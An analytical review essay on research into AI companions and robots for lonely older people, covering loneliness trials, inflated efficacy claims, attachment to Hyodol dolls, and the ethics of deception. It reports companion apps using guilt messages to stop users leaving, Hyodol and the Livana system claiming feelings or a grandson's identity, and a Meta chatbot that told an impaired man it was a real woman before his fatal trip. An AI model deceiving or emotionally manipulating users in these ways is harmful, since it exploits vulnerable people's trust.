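Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, tested BOCCO emo, a small talking robot from the Japanese company Yukai Engineering. They randomised 73 people aged 65 and over who lived alone in and around Tokyo and scored as lonely on a three-question version of the UCLA scale. Of these, 68 completed both questionnaires, 34 in each group. The average age was 82, and 94% were women.

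A participant who wanted to talk left the robot a voice message. A trained operator wrote a reply, which the robot spoke aloud. Operators worked in shifts around the clock. Software handled scheduled messages such as greetings, quizzes and reminders about medicine and meals. Relatives could also type messages for the robot to read out. Participants averaged 5.5 exchanges a day. The control group had no robot or substitute activity for the four weeks, but could borrow a robot afterwards.

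Loneliness fell by 3.7 points in the robot group, from 41.2 to 37.4, and by 0.6 points among the controls. The difference is 3.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 5.9), so the true effect could be almost too small to notice or nearly twice the estimate. Murayama and Takase had planned the trial around a difference of 7 points, which an earlier study had found with Paro, a robot seal. That is above the top of their interval. Still, the controls' scores hardly changed, so the passage of time explains little of the improvement.

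Well-being also rose by 1.9 points more than in the control group on a 25-point scale. The trial found no significant effect on depression, self-rated health or how often people laughed. The estimated effect on contact with friends and relatives was 0.1 extra contacts a month, which fits the earlier point that a companion may relieve loneliness without reducing isolation. However, that estimate is imprecise, with an interval of about eight contacts a month in either direction.

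The main difficulty is that human operators wrote the robot's replies. One 90-year-old participant said that talking to a robot can feel mechanical but that this was "similar to interpersonal communication". The participant was in fact talking with a person, whose replies the robot read aloud. Murayama and Takase think their findings probably carry over to automated robots, because users of those describe similar experiences. That seems too hopeful, because similar comments don't imply similar changes in score, and participants said the human-written replies made the conversations feel authentic.

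The trial is better evidence for a staffed message service that answers at night than for an AI companion. A language model might work equally well, but showing that would require another group with the same robot and no operators. A further group could receive the operators' messages by telephone to test whether the robot adds anything.

The trial also excluded people with cognitive or physical impairments, which the researchers judged from home visits and from whether a person had Japan's official certification for long-term care. Its results therefore can't support Cheongju's practice of lending companions to people with dementia.

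### Did the loneliest people gain most?

In October 2026 the same researchers published a second analysis, *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention* (Murayama and Takase, 2026). By then the control group had used the robot too, so the researchers pooled both groups (67 people) and looked at who had improved. Loneliness fell by 2.6 points on average, but individual results ranged from an 18-point fall to a 13-point rise.

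People who had seen or spoken to others less often beforehand improved more, by about two points for each step down a three-step scale of contact. People who started out lonelier also improved more. But the pooled analysis has no control group, and regression to the mean would make the loneliest people appear to improve most even if the robot did nothing. Murayama and Takase acknowledge this and treat both results as ideas for future trials. If trials confirm them, the results could help an agency with few robots decide who should get one first.

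The details are also open to doubt. The averages in the two papers imply that the former controls improved by about 1.5 points when they got the robot, compared with 3.7 in the first group. Yet the second paper's statistical model gives the opposite order, with the first group improving 3.2 points less than the former controls. Adjusting for other characteristics could reverse the order, but a coding error seems at least as likely. The second paper also estimates the effect of holding long-term care certification, although the first states that no participant held it. Until these discrepancies are explained, the finding about social contact is a weak basis for deciding who gets a robot.

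### Where ElliQ's 95% comes from

In August 2023 New York State's Office for the Aging and Intuition Robotics announced results from their programme. *NYSOFA combats aging adult loneliness with ElliQ robot* (Wessling, 2023) reported that the robot had reduced loneliness by 95%. Taken literally, a reduction that large would lower a person's UCLA loneliness score from 50 to between 21 and 22, close to the lowest possible score.

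The following month, the agency's director, Greg Olsen, told Fry instead that 95% of users had reported a reduction in loneliness. That is a much weaker claim, because it counts users who feel slightly less lonely the same as those who feel much less lonely. Fry also found that a little over 300 New Yorkers had received an ElliQ, not the more than 800 Wessling reported, and that 834 was the programme's target. According to Broadbent and colleagues, the 95% figure comes from 107 people who had kept the robot for at least 30 days.

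The programmes used a short questionnaire, the CoBot-I-7, in which people judge the robot's effect on them, including whether they feel less lonely when it is with them. ElliQ asks the questions itself, so users tell the robot whether it helps. Their answers record how they see the change, looking back. There is no comparison with a loneliness score taken before the robot came, or with the scores of people who never had one.

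In a larger survey of ElliQ users, the reported benefit depends on which answers count as improvement. Intuition Robotics offered the questionnaire to 278 people, and 173 completed it. According to a company blog post, *The Results Are In* (Andruszkiewicz, 2023), ElliQ "reduced loneliness for 95.9% of respondents". Broadbent and colleagues, who give the same response numbers, report that 80% agreed or strongly agreed that they felt less lonely with the robot. The blog post's figure probably includes milder agreement. On a similar question about quality of life, the paper's figure rises from 74% to 90% when "somewhat better" counts as an improvement.

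Another problem is that the 105 people who didn't answer had used the robot on fewer days. If none of them felt less lonely, the share who did would fall from 80% to about half of everyone asked. That assumption is probably too pessimistic, but the survey also missed anyone who gave the robot back within a month, and those people were the least likely to have liked it.

The survey does show that most people who keep an ElliQ and answer its questions regard it as good company. Marie Defrancesco, an 82-year-old in Rye Brook who had cried every night since her sister died, told Fry that the robot "changed my life a lot". She had been grieving for six years, so the passage of time alone is a less likely explanation in her case than in Elicati's. Accounts like hers are a good reason to run a trial, but they can't supply the missing comparison. The stronger claim is still being repeated, and *'She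 Makes Me Laugh'* (Small, 2026) again describes ElliQ as "reducing loneliness by 95%".

### The randomised ElliQ trial

The ElliQ paper, led by the health psychologist Elizabeth Broadbent, is based on a survey of 173 people. It describes no control group or random allocation, and it ends by calling for randomised trials. Some coverage nevertheless suggests that ElliQ has already passed a large randomised trial. *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics' ElliQ provides companionship* (Demaitre, 2024) cites Broadbent as saying that over 200 people were enrolled, and adds that the study ran "with randomized controls". In the same article, Broadbent says the next step would be a trial with "half with ElliQ and half with something else". The confusion may have started with the company's blog post, which refers to a "randomized group of users", apparently meaning users picked at random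 to take the survey.

There is also a randomised trial of ElliQ, though it is much less well known. Baycrest's *Effects of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults* is the registry entry for a study by a Canadian research hospital and a senior-living group in San Francisco. Participants either received the robot for eight weeks or waited eight weeks for it, and both groups completed the full UCLA scale at the start, after nine weeks and after 18. This design would have let the researchers answer the question that the New York survey could not. They planned to enrol 100 people, but the registry lists 54, and the study ended in July 2020, a few months into the pandemic.

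The registry entry contains no results, and Broadbent and colleagues do not discuss the trial in their 2024 paper. There may be an innocent explanation, such as lockdowns changing everyone's loneliness halfway through. But unpublished trials more often have disappointing results than impressive ones, so an agency about to sign a contract for ElliQ could reasonably ask Intuition Robotics what this one found.

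### CareCall and solitary deaths

The Yonsei University evaluation of CareCall, which Naver published in 2026, credits the service with preventing deaths. According to the body of the report, solitary deaths among people aged 60 and over rose both in regions that adopted CareCall and in those that did not, but the increase was 44.2% smaller in the CareCall regions. If the rate rose by 10 deaths per million people elsewhere, it rose by about 5.6 in the CareCall regions. The report's summary presents this as a 44.2% reduction in solitary deaths.

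The researchers compared the change in regions with the service to the change in similar regions without it. This is a sensible method, but their data on solitary deaths covered only two provinces with the service and two without, so an unrelated event in any of the four could have produced the difference. They also had to use solitary deaths at all ages, and people over 60 accounted for slightly less than half of these. As a check, they looked at unclaimed bodies of people aged 60 and over and found a consistent trend.

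The researchers had more data on hospital use, from 43 districts with CareCall and 43 without. Relative to the comparison districts, emergency-room visits by people over 60 fell by 9.2% and hospital visits rose by 1.5%, which the researchers interpret as a shift towards prevention. A weakness of this evidence is that few people used the service. The researchers estimate that the effect on emergency visits was worth 0.84 billion won at actual levels of use, and would be worth 417.2 billion won if a fifth of all Koreans over 60 were users. If the 43 districts are of average size, that roughly 500-fold difference implies that only about one in 500 older residents there was using CareCall.

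So few users could hardly have cut emergency visits across whole districts by 9.2%. Even if every user had stopped going, the total would have dropped by a fraction of one per cent, unless users had previously made a vastly disproportionate share of the visits. Most of the fall must have another cause, and the pandemic is an obvious candidate because the data run from 2017 to 2023. The same objection applies to the 44.2% difference in solitary deaths. Councils do enrol people at high risk of dying alone, but users would have to account for an enormous share of that risk to produce such a difference.

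The larger total, 14.4 billion won, comes from a separate survey of the institutions that use CareCall. For each benefit, the researchers multiplied the number of cases by a money value and by the share of credit they gave the service. About three-quarters of the total is for suicides and solitary deaths, for which they used the number of risks detected as the number of cases. This treats every person the service flagged as someone who would otherwise have died, and gives CareCall 100% of the credit for preventing the death.

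Most people at risk of suicide do not die by it, even without a phone call. If one flagged person in 20 would have died and the service saved every one of them, the 11 billion won for these deaths would fall to about 0.55 billion. The result also depends heavily on age, because the researchers value a life by lost future earnings. They put a middle-aged person's life at about 444 million won and that of someone in the oldest group at 5.6 million. Sixteen flagged middle-aged people would be enough to account for the entire 7 billion won for suicide prevention.

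Naver presents the two calculations as confirming each other, although one total is 17 times the other. They don't strictly contradict each other, because the smaller one covers only emergency visits. The most believable benefit in the evaluation is that referrals prompted by CareCall may have stopped some illnesses from getting worse. Its figures work out to 816 cases in which an official judged that this had happened. These judgments are opinions, and the researchers halved the value of the cases to allow for other causes, but a weekly call could plausibly lead to a doctor's appointment.

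### What the other studies show

Two 2026 reviews pooled the research on older people and seem to disagree. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) covers 17 studies of robots, voice assistants and chatbots, including two on Hyodol. Too few of the studies had usable control groups, so the reviewers measured only how users changed from before they used the agents to after. Loneliness fell by 0.35 standard deviations, a small to moderate amount, and no study found that it got worse.

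Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, included only randomised trials. They found eight, with 611 participants, and no significant effect on loneliness. The average effect was larger, at 0.67 standard deviations, so this result doesn't show that the benefit disappears once there is a control group. Only three of the trials, all small, measured loneliness, and their results varied so much that the confidence interval runs from a very large improvement to a serious worsening.

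Individual studies have had mixed results. Murayama and Takase cite earlier care-home trials in which loneliness fell with Paro and with Aibo, Sony's robot dog, but they also cite a two-week UK trial of Pepper, a humanoid robot, that found no significant change among 33 participants, including controls. In *Older adults using Pleo for two weeks* (Baisch and Kolling, 2026), 29 people used a robot dinosaur, most of them slightly less as the days passed. Those with little social support became less accepting of it in some respects. Baisch and Kolling suggest that time with a machine might remind lonely people of what they are missing. This seems to conflict with the Tokyo finding that people with little contact improved most, though the Tokyo participants had an operator who wrote back, while the dinosaur can't converse.

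Nearly all of this research predates current technology. Only one of the 17 studies in Satake and colleagues' review used a large language model. Earlier companions often misunderstood people or repeated themselves. A companion that can follow a story about someone's late husband might well do better, but no published trial has yet shown this in older people living alone.

Agencies also have to consider what else the money could buy. Bergsträsser and colleagues found that programmes without technology, such as group meetings and courses, tended to reduce loneliness more than technological ones did, and that combinations of the two looked promising. The trials weren't good enough to show more than a tendency. A group that meets in the afternoon also can't help someone who is unable to leave the house, or who is awake and frightened at night.

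### Depression and physical health

The evidence for an effect on depression is somewhat stronger. Across seven randomised trials, Gou and colleagues found that symptoms fell by a quarter of a standard deviation compared with controls. The effect was small, but the results were largely consistent across trials, and Gou and colleagues rated their certainty as moderate.

Few of those trials tested anything like a companion kept in someone's home, however. Several offered robot sessions once or twice a week, and one tested computerised memory training with no companion at all. The closest match is a 12-week American trial with 50 participants, in which one group had a conversational voice system to use twice a day and whenever else they needed it. Programmes built around mental exercises gave more consistent results than those built around company, but a benefit from structured training doesn't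 necessarily extend to everyday conversation with a robot.

The review *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia* describes a randomised trial of the companion robot Kabochan with 103 nursing-home residents with dementia. Carers' distress over residents' psychiatric symptoms was lower at week 16, and the symptoms returned after the researchers took the robot away, which is good evidence that the robot caused the improvement. But nursing homes have staff on hand, which most users of care companions do not, and the studies in this review rarely measured loneliness.

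Evidence on physical health is scarcer still. Self-rated health didn't change in Tokyo, and Olsen's statement that ElliQ users' health improved is based on their own reports. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (Zhang and Qin, 2026) found that studies of people just home from hospital concentrated on rehabilitation, monitoring and continuity of care, and seldom made loneliness a main outcome. These patients might be an ideal group for studying loneliness, because they go overnight from constant attention to none.

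### Trials that have yet to report

Two larger trials should improve the evidence. Seoul National University's *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence care call service for older adults* (2025) is a registered trial of automated calls much like CareCall's, but built on a platform from SKT, a rival Korean company. The researchers randomly assigned people on low incomes who already receive public care to either two calls a week for 12 weeks or their usual care alone. They enrolled 400 participants, which may include some of the care workers they are also studying. They are measuring loneliness, depression, frailty, cognition and self-rated health. The trial was due to finish in March 2026, and the researchers intend to publish by March 2027.

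The trial's control group still receives home visits and telephone checks from care staff, so the trial will show what AI calls add to an existing service, which is what a Korean council needs to know. It won't show whether two extra calls a week from a person would have helped more. The trial is registered as double-blind, but participants will almost certainly know whether they are getting calls from a machine.

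In the other trial, *AI companion and the mental health of the elderly*, Huang, Qie and Sun (2025) planned to randomise whole villages in the Chinese province of Jiangsu, with about 400 older people in total. People in villages given the companion were to talk to it at least once a day for six months, ending in June 2026. That is far longer than the four weeks in Tokyo, and long enough for the novelty to wear off. Randomising whole villages keeps neighbours from sharing the companion across groups, but it makes the number of villages, which the registration does not give, as important as the number of people. The trial has no results yet.

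Lady Davis Institute's *Humanoid Robot vs Treatment as Usual for Loneliness* was to test a robot called Grace with 74 care-home residents, using assessors who did not know who had met the robot, but the registry now lists the study as withdrawn. Neither the Seoul nor the Jiangsu registration includes emotional dependence among its outcomes, so both trials could show that people feel less lonely without measuring how much they have come to need the companion.

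## How users become attached

Jin Deok-soon, a widow in South Korea, borrowed a Hyodol doll from a community welfare centre for three months and then could not bear to return it. "Without it, I feel bored and lonely," she told the Korea Herald for *Can AI robots replace family?* (2026), an article about four older people with companions from local welfare programmes. Attachment is a bond in which a person seeks the companion for comfort and feels distress at losing it. It is not harmful in itself. People form attachments to spouses and dogs, and they would probably stop using a companion if they felt no attachment to it.

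### Four signs of attachment

The psychiatrist John Bowlby developed attachment theory to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers, and later researchers extended it to adults. According to the theory, stress triggers an inborn tendency to seek out a particular figure for protection. Such a bond has four signs: the person tries to stay close to the figure, turns to it for comfort when upset (a "safe haven"), draws enough security from it to do other things (a "secure base"), and becomes distressed at separation.

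De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that users of AI companions show all four signs of attachment. Much of the evidence comes from people who chose to use the companion app Replika. An 80-year-old whose council supplies a doll is in a different position, so each sign needs checking in older users too.

Seeking closeness is the easiest sign of attachment to find, because a companion that is always available takes almost no effort to reach. In interviews with 14 Replika users, people described talking to the app every day, and some kept it open while they worked. In another study, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship. This suggests that a companion's persona affects how close users feel to it, although people who choose Replika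 may also differ from those who choose ChatGPT.

Older users stay close to their companions as well. Kim Choong-ki, a man in his 60s, told the Korea Herald that he sometimes takes his Hyodol to the laundromat. *AI Robots and Dolls for Elderly Care* (Jung and Kim, 2026) analyses interviews that Song first published in 2022 with seven Hyodol users aged 69 to 80 who lived alone. One of them, a 77-year-old woman, always sleeps beside her doll. She once woke up vomiting and so dizzy that she thought she would die, and she pressed the doll's hand to call her daughter, who rushed over. Attachment theory predicts that people will stay near a source of protection, but people also keep alarm pendants within reach for protection.

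De Freitas reports experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal. The relief came mainly from feeling heard. It recurred daily over a week but did not build up. In a later experiment by another team, daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot did, though the human pairs had briefly met in person first.

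A warm voice and a memory of earlier conversations could make people feel heard. Hyodol responds to sadness or tiredness with phrases such as "I'm here with you". Appearing to remember may matter more than actually remembering, since users of the voice assistant ARC felt that it tailored conversations to them even though it made little use of its notes.

Evidence for the secure base is the weakest, as De Freitas acknowledges. In a six-week trial, college students with a wellness companion felt more connected to their university than students without one. But a 21-day randomised trial with 183 people found that chatting daily with a companion had no overall effect on social health compared with playing word games. Kim Choong-ki began going for walks after he got his Hyodol, which fits a secure base, but the doll also kept telling him to go outside. Yoon Jae-duk, who has a small robot called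 Dasom, seems to show the reverse. His conversations at senior centres rarely last long, and he told the Korea Herald that he wants "to come home quickly and talk with Dasom".

Researchers in Osaka looked directly for separation distress by lending a humanoid robot for one to four months to 13 people with an average age of 83, most of whom had some cognitive decline. *Long-term effect of the absence of a companion robot on older adults* (2023) reports that the participants became distressed after the researchers took the robot away, although they were glad to have had it. One of Song's interviewees felt "empty and fearful" while her Hyodol was away for repair, partly because she missed its company and partly because she worried about facing an emergency alone.

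De Freitas goes further and calls AI companions "hyper" attachment objects, meaning that they provoke these responses unusually strongly. De Freitas bases this on a comparison of seven features, all of which AI companions have. Other people can be empathetic and affirming, but they are not always available and sometimes judge. Pets are available and uncritical but cannot appear to understand a problem. Bang Chun-ja, who prefers her doll to people, gives a similar reason in Arab News' *In aging South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026): "when I'm with Hyodol, I never get hurt."

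However, the comparison is De Freitas's own classification, and none of the studies above varied one feature at a time. To test whether greetings create attachment, researchers would have to give one group a doll that greets them at the door and another group the same doll without the greeting.

### Caring for the companion

Users can also become attached by looking after the companion. Attachment theory describes a separate caregiving tendency, which moves people to protect someone who seems distressed or vulnerable. A companion that appears to need its user can trigger this tendency too. De Freitas argues that a user who leaves such a companion both gives up a source of comfort and abandons something that seems to need her.

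Experiments support part of this account. De Freitas and colleagues audited popular companion apps and found that most or all of them tried to manipulate users who said goodbye. (The count is five of five in the paper's text but five of six in its reference list.) Some messages appealed to guilt, such as "I exist solely for you, remember?", and one described the companion grabbing the user's wrist. In a general-population sample, such tactics made people engage for longer.

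The claim about human relationships is still conjecture. De Freitas proposes that companions displace human contact mainly because users give them the care and attention they would otherwise have given to other people. A woman who frets about leaving her doll alone, for example, might stop visiting a sick neighbour. The more common explanation is that users who get enough comfort from a machine have less reason to seek out friends, who are also less predictable.

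The paper derives two predictions from this idea. The first is that guilt appeals should keep people engaged longer the more attached they already are. The second is that feelings of responsibility or guilt should help explain any link between using a companion and seeing less of other people, even after researchers account for comfort-seeking. De Freitas reports no test of either.

De Freitas suspects that older people who have lost relatives or pets are especially vulnerable, because they have few others to look after. But having few others to look after could also mean they have little care to divert from people to the doll, which may give them an outlet they would otherwise lack. The risk of displacement seems greater for a user who still has a husband, a neighbour or a grandchild who needs her.

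### Hyodol, a grandchild who needs looking after

Hyodol's maker deliberately encourages attachment by giving users a doll to care for. The company's founder, Kim Ji-hee, told AFP that many older Koreans spent their lives working to provide for their families and feel "a profound sense of emptiness" once nobody needs them. She therefore made the doll's character depend on its user. In TaiwanPlus' *S. Korea Turns to AI Dolls To Keep Older People Company*, she describes it as "a child who cannot survive without grandmother".

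The doll's script continues this throughout the day. When the user comes home, the doll says "I waited for you all day" and asks to go along next time. It asks her to pat its head, hold its hand or share her snacks, although it cannot eat. According to Jung and Kim, its high, childish voice and soft body also invite protection. It words reminders as concern ("You haven't eaten yet, right?"). Its name comes from *hyo*, the Korean word for filial piety, and it does some of the caring that the young owe the old while also asking for care itself.

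Many users respond as Kim Ji-hee hoped. Todaii News cites a 2024 study in which many older people gave the doll a pet name, bought it baby clothes and put it to bed. *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (2025) includes photographs of dolls under blankets and in hand-knitted hats, one with a note reading "Thanks to you!" One of Song's interviewees, a 69-year-old woman, cut up an old dress so that she and her doll would match. The 77-year-old who had called her daughter through the doll took it along when she sat for her memorial portrait. She said she wanted to introduce it to her late son in the next world.

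These bonds took time to form, typically deepening after the first month. Some of the seven disliked the doll at first, calling it "childish" or "parrot-like", and one woman said getting it made her feel miserable. The Osaka researchers cite a study that found a different pattern. In that study, 14 older people met the humanoid robot Pepper twice a week for four weeks. Their attachment did not change significantly, and two were highly attached throughout. Living with a robot may produce a gradual change that short appointments do not, but both groups are too small to settle the question.

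Song chose to interview people without pets or relatives nearby, so their bonds were probably stronger than those most users form. The interviews can't show how common such bonds are.

It is also unclear whether touching the doll helps as much as talking to it. The Hyodol depression study followed 278 users for about six months and recorded how they used the doll. The roughly 20 users who started conversations most often improved by 4.7 points on a 15-point depression scale, compared with 1.0 point for a similar number who did so least often. The researchers found no such link for stroking or tapping the doll. However, the study had no control group, and people may talk more because their mood is improving.

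In *Dual impacts of anthropomorphic relationships with companion robots at home*, Yoon, Lee and Sohn (2026) examined the harms as well as the benefits of these relationships for older Hyodol users living alone. They used grounded theory, a method in which researchers build categories from what people tell them instead of testing a hypothesis. They identified four ways in which users treated the doll as human: feeling warmth and attachment towards it, finding empathy in its conversation, regarding it as competent, and believing that they and the doll looked after each other.

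Users' relationships with the doll gave them emotional support, social engagement, mental stimulation and a greater sense of autonomy. They also led to excessive dependence, frustration, and anxiety about the duty to care for the doll. That anxiety is the closest thing to direct evidence that caring for a companion can harm older people. One of Song's interviewees described something similar: when she went out without her Hyodol, she felt that it "wanted to come along". A user who hears on every return that the doll waited all day might enjoy the welcome, or she might start coming home early. A grounded theory study can show that both reactions occur, but not which is more common.

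Jung and Kim warn that closeness to the doll may also make people unusually receptive to its prompts. This helps when the doll reminds someone to take blood-pressure tablets, but other researchers cited in the Osaka paper point out that a companion could use the same bond to sell products or to change whom a person sees.

### How human should a companion seem?

A study from Singapore appears to suggest that companions should be less human-like. Researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design asked 140 people aged 60 to 89 to try Ami Chat, a talking chatbot with a cartoon avatar of a friendly Singaporean woman. Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don't Pretend To Be Human* (2026) reports that participants who saw it as more human-like were less inclined to use it. The lead researcher, Yow Wei Quin, concluded that people may not want "chatbots that pretend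 to be people".

The finding in Asia Research News' *Chatbot companions win over older adults by being genuine rather than 'human'* is narrower than the headline suggests. It appeared only once the researchers accounted for how close the conversation felt. Among people who felt equally close to Ami Chat, those who found it more human-like tended to be less keen on it. But a human manner may help a conversation feel close, and closeness made people keener, so a more human design could still have a positive effect overall.

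Everyone in the study also used the same chatbot, so the researchers compared different opinions of a single design. They asked about intentions after one session, and the answers are weak evidence of how people would feel after a year. The Osaka paper cites a contrary online study, in which older adults shown pictures of robots preferred the human-like ones.

The stronger finding from Singapore is that people's intention to use the chatbot was closely tied to how social the conversation felt. Practical factors such as ease of use and health explained 26% of the variation in that intention. The chatbot's perceived human-likeness, its authenticity and how much the exchange felt like talking to a friend explained another 27%.

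A companion can also look artificial and still claim human feelings. People are unlikely to mistake Hyodol's cloth body for a child's, but the doll tells its user that it loves her. The Singapore results don't show whether older people object to that kind of pretence. Some do worry that companions may replace human contact. Satake and colleagues held hands-on discussions with 17 older Londoners and lent a robot for a week to eight people with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka (*Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people*, 2026). Both groups saw some value in the robot but raised this concern.

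### The dispute over deception

Hyodol has no feelings that would make "I waited for you all day" true. In 2002, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that owners of robot pets benefit significantly only if they "systematically delude themselves" about the relationship. He held that people have a weak duty to see the world accurately, and that designers act unethically when they encourage owners to breach it. Robert and Linda Sparrow applied the argument to the care of older people in *In the hands of machines?* (2006). In a passage that the Osaka paper quotes, they call failing to see the world accurately "itself a (minor) moral failure".

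Under that version of the argument, much of the fault lies with the user, which seems harsh on a lonely widow. Under another version, drawn from Kant's ethics, the maker is at fault, because deliberately deceiving someone treats her as an object to manipulate, even if she ends up happier. Critics also worry about what older people lose when machines replace people. A cleaner who asks where to put the armchair lets an older person decide and respects her decision, and a robot that carries out her wishes cannot offer that respect.

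Defenders reply that users often know what the companion is and play along, and the Hyodol interviews support them. The woman who bought her doll a necklace said she was treating it "as I would a human child" and described it as "like my son". People who had mistaken a doll for a child would not make such comparisons. The four users in the Korea Herald called their companions "human" or "family", but people also describe dogs this way without believing they are human.

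If these users know the truth and still benefit, Sparrow's 2002 claim that significant benefit requires delusion looks wrong. But knowing the truth may not protect them from the other risks of attachment. In the Pepper study, everyone who considered the robot deceptive was at least moderately attached to it. The ethicists Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey argued in 2012 that even people who know something is a robot can credit it with more social understanding than it has. A user might know that her companion is software and still expect it to notice that she is seriously ill.

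Another reply is that comfort has value whatever its source. Jung and Kim cite Kate Darling and David Gunkel, who suggest that the moral value of these exchanges may lie in the user's experience of care rather than in what the machine is. This is persuasive when a frightened person calms down at three in the morning. But on its own, it would also excuse a son who keeps promising visits he never intends to make, since his mother enjoys looking forward to them. The argument needs a limit on which pleasant falsehoods are acceptable. One limit, from a British research council's principles, is that makers should not use an illusion of emotion to exploit vulnerable users.

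Hyodol differs from pets and dolls, which defenders also cite as sources of comfort that society accepts. A dog really can be pleased that its owner is home. Dolls are a closer comparison, but the owner of an ordinary doll imagines its feelings, whereas Hyodol's speech implies that it has them. The maker could easily reduce this difference. According to Jung and Kim, the doll's greetings include both "Welcome back" and "I missed you", and only the second implies a feeling. A trial could test whether users become less fond of the doll when it uses only greetings that don't imply feelings. If they don't, the maker would have little reason to keep the ones that do.

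### When the user cannot remember that it is a machine

Suppose a woman with dementia has a talking doll at home. Her daughter explains at breakfast that it is a machine, but by lunchtime the woman believes it is a child who lives with her.

A user whose illness prevents her from seeing the world accurately cannot have a duty to do so, so the Sparrows' appeal to that duty has little force in her case. The objection to the maker and the supplier becomes stronger, because they can foresee that she will be deceived. The defence that users play along also fails, because to pretend, she would have to remain aware of the truth while acting as if something else were so.

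Her comfort still matters, but so does everything else she feels and does because of the false belief. She might give Hyodol her own lunch, or become frantic because she thinks the child is refusing food, whereas a user who knows it cannot eat can offer it a biscuit as a game. Some care homes give ordinary dolls to residents with dementia, and staff may go along with a resident who thinks hers is a baby, but they can step in when she starts to worry about it. A woman living alone may have nobody to do that until morning.

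Telling her that she is talking to an AI helps only while she remembers it, and each reminder may upset her as if it were fresh news. Her family could ask her early in the illness, while she can still understand the question, whether she would want such a companion later. She might feel differently once she believed the child was real, but asking would give her some say in the decision.

A care home in south-western France is trying a more direct form of deception. Blick's *En France, l'IA se met au service des malades d'Alzheimer* (2026) describes a care assistant handing a telephone to Mme R., an 83-year-old resident with Alzheimer's disease, who then talks to Livana, an AI system that speaks in the voice of her grandson, Bastien. She proudly tells it that she has paid her taxes, a subject she returns to many times a day. After about ten minutes she tires and hands the phone back.

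Seven of the home's 29 residents with Alzheimer's are trying Livana. Families and the home's psychologist set it up with happy memories from each person's life. The home uses it to calm very agitated residents without medication. It can also keep them occupied when the home is short-staffed.

Livana imitates a real grandchild rather than an invented one like Hyodol. Chinese regulators proposed in December 2025 to ban this practice for older users. The deception is easiest to defend when the alternative is a sedative. A few minutes of false belief may harm Mme R. less than the drug would, and an assistant is there if the call goes badly. It is harder to defend when it covers for missing staff, because it then serves the institution at least as much as the resident. Mme R. may also think that Bastien phoned, and he may feel less need to do so. Blick gives no measurements of how residents fared,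 so the only evidence it offers for the calming effect is the word of those running the trial.

A robot can engage an older person in conversation without impersonating anyone. The same article describes Michèle, a 72-year-old patient at a Paris hospital, chatting with Miroki, an orange robot with large ears and a cartoon face. Miroki asks how it could be useful in the hospital, and she suggests reading to people who cannot read for themselves. But Michèle follows the conversation easily, so her example doesn't show that Miroki would calm Mme R.

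### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey, acted on what a chatbot told him. Reuters reported in August 2025 that he had been cognitively impaired since a stroke and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. On Facebook Messenger he talked to "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot persona made for general users rather than for care. It flirted with him, repeatedly assured him that it was a real woman, and invited him to an address in New York.

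One evening in March 2025 he set out with a suitcase to catch a train. His wife and daughter had tried to talk him out of going, and the family had called the police, who said they could not keep him at home. He fell near a car park in New Brunswick, injured his head and neck, and died after three days on life support.

Messenger had labelled the persona as AI and opened the chat with a notice that AI generated the messages. A healthy user might have remembered that notice when the chatbot later claimed to be real, but Wongbandue seems to have believed the claim. His family were with him that day but could not correct him, because he brushed off his wife's questions about whom he was visiting and they learned of the chatbot only afterwards. His wife feared that someone meant to rob him. Mme R., by contrast, lives in a protected unit, and nothing in her reported call gave her a reason to leave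 it.

His death suggests two minimum rules for companions used by people with cognitive impairment: they should never claim to be a real person, and they should never invite the user to meet. Livana breaks the first rule by design, since it speaks as Bastien. It could also break the second by telling Mme R. that he was waiting for her outside.

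## When attachment becomes dependence

A user becomes emotionally dependent on her companion when relying on it for comfort displaces other support, or when she suffers distress or harm because it is unavailable. She can be fond of it and talk to it for hours without being dependent. In a large British trial, friendly chatbots produced more early signs of dependence within a month than cold, formal ones did. But the participants came from the general population and talked to the chatbot for only a few minutes a day, so the trial is a poor guide to how often frail people living alone become dependent.

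### Telling dependence from heavy use

Whether the companion has replaced other support is a better sign of dependence than hours of use. A woman who chats with it while she cooks can spend as many hours on it as one who can't get through the evening alone. A user who stops ringing her sister because the AI is easier company has lost support that a user who talks to both still has.

If she can't eat, sleep or calm down when the companion is unavailable, that is a much stronger sign of dependence than sadness. People miss whatever they are attached to, so sadness alone is not enough to show dependence. Losing control over her use is also a much stronger sign, for instance if she keeps talking until two in the morning after deciding to stop at eleven.

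Dependence can do more harm when the stakes are higher, although high stakes don't themselves make anyone dependent. If a companion fails or answers badly, a person who relies on it to choose television programmes might have a dull evening, while someone who relies on it to get through suicidal thoughts could die.

### Rating dependence in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) applied similar criteria to 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain did the work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. A language model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a second model rated the rest on several scales. The table shows the scale for "reliance and dependency", with approximate frequencies from Anthropic's published summary.

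| Level | Typical signs | Share of conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | The AI is one resource among many, and the user manages normally without it | About 99% |
| Mild | The user checks with it habitually or feels uneasy without it, but still copes | 1 in 150 |
| Moderate | The user has difficulty managing without it and takes most problems to it first | 1 in 450 to 500 |
| Severe | The user cannot function without it, and other support has collapsed | 1 in 2,500 |

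The researchers told the rating model not to treat extensive use as dependence. Someone could exchange 100 messages with the chatbot about a complicated task, or consult it about every part of life, and still score "none". The deciding question was "What happens when the AI is unavailable?" Affection, such as calling the chatbot a friend, belonged on a separate attachment scale, where severe ratings were about twice as common as on the dependence scale, at 1 in 1,200.

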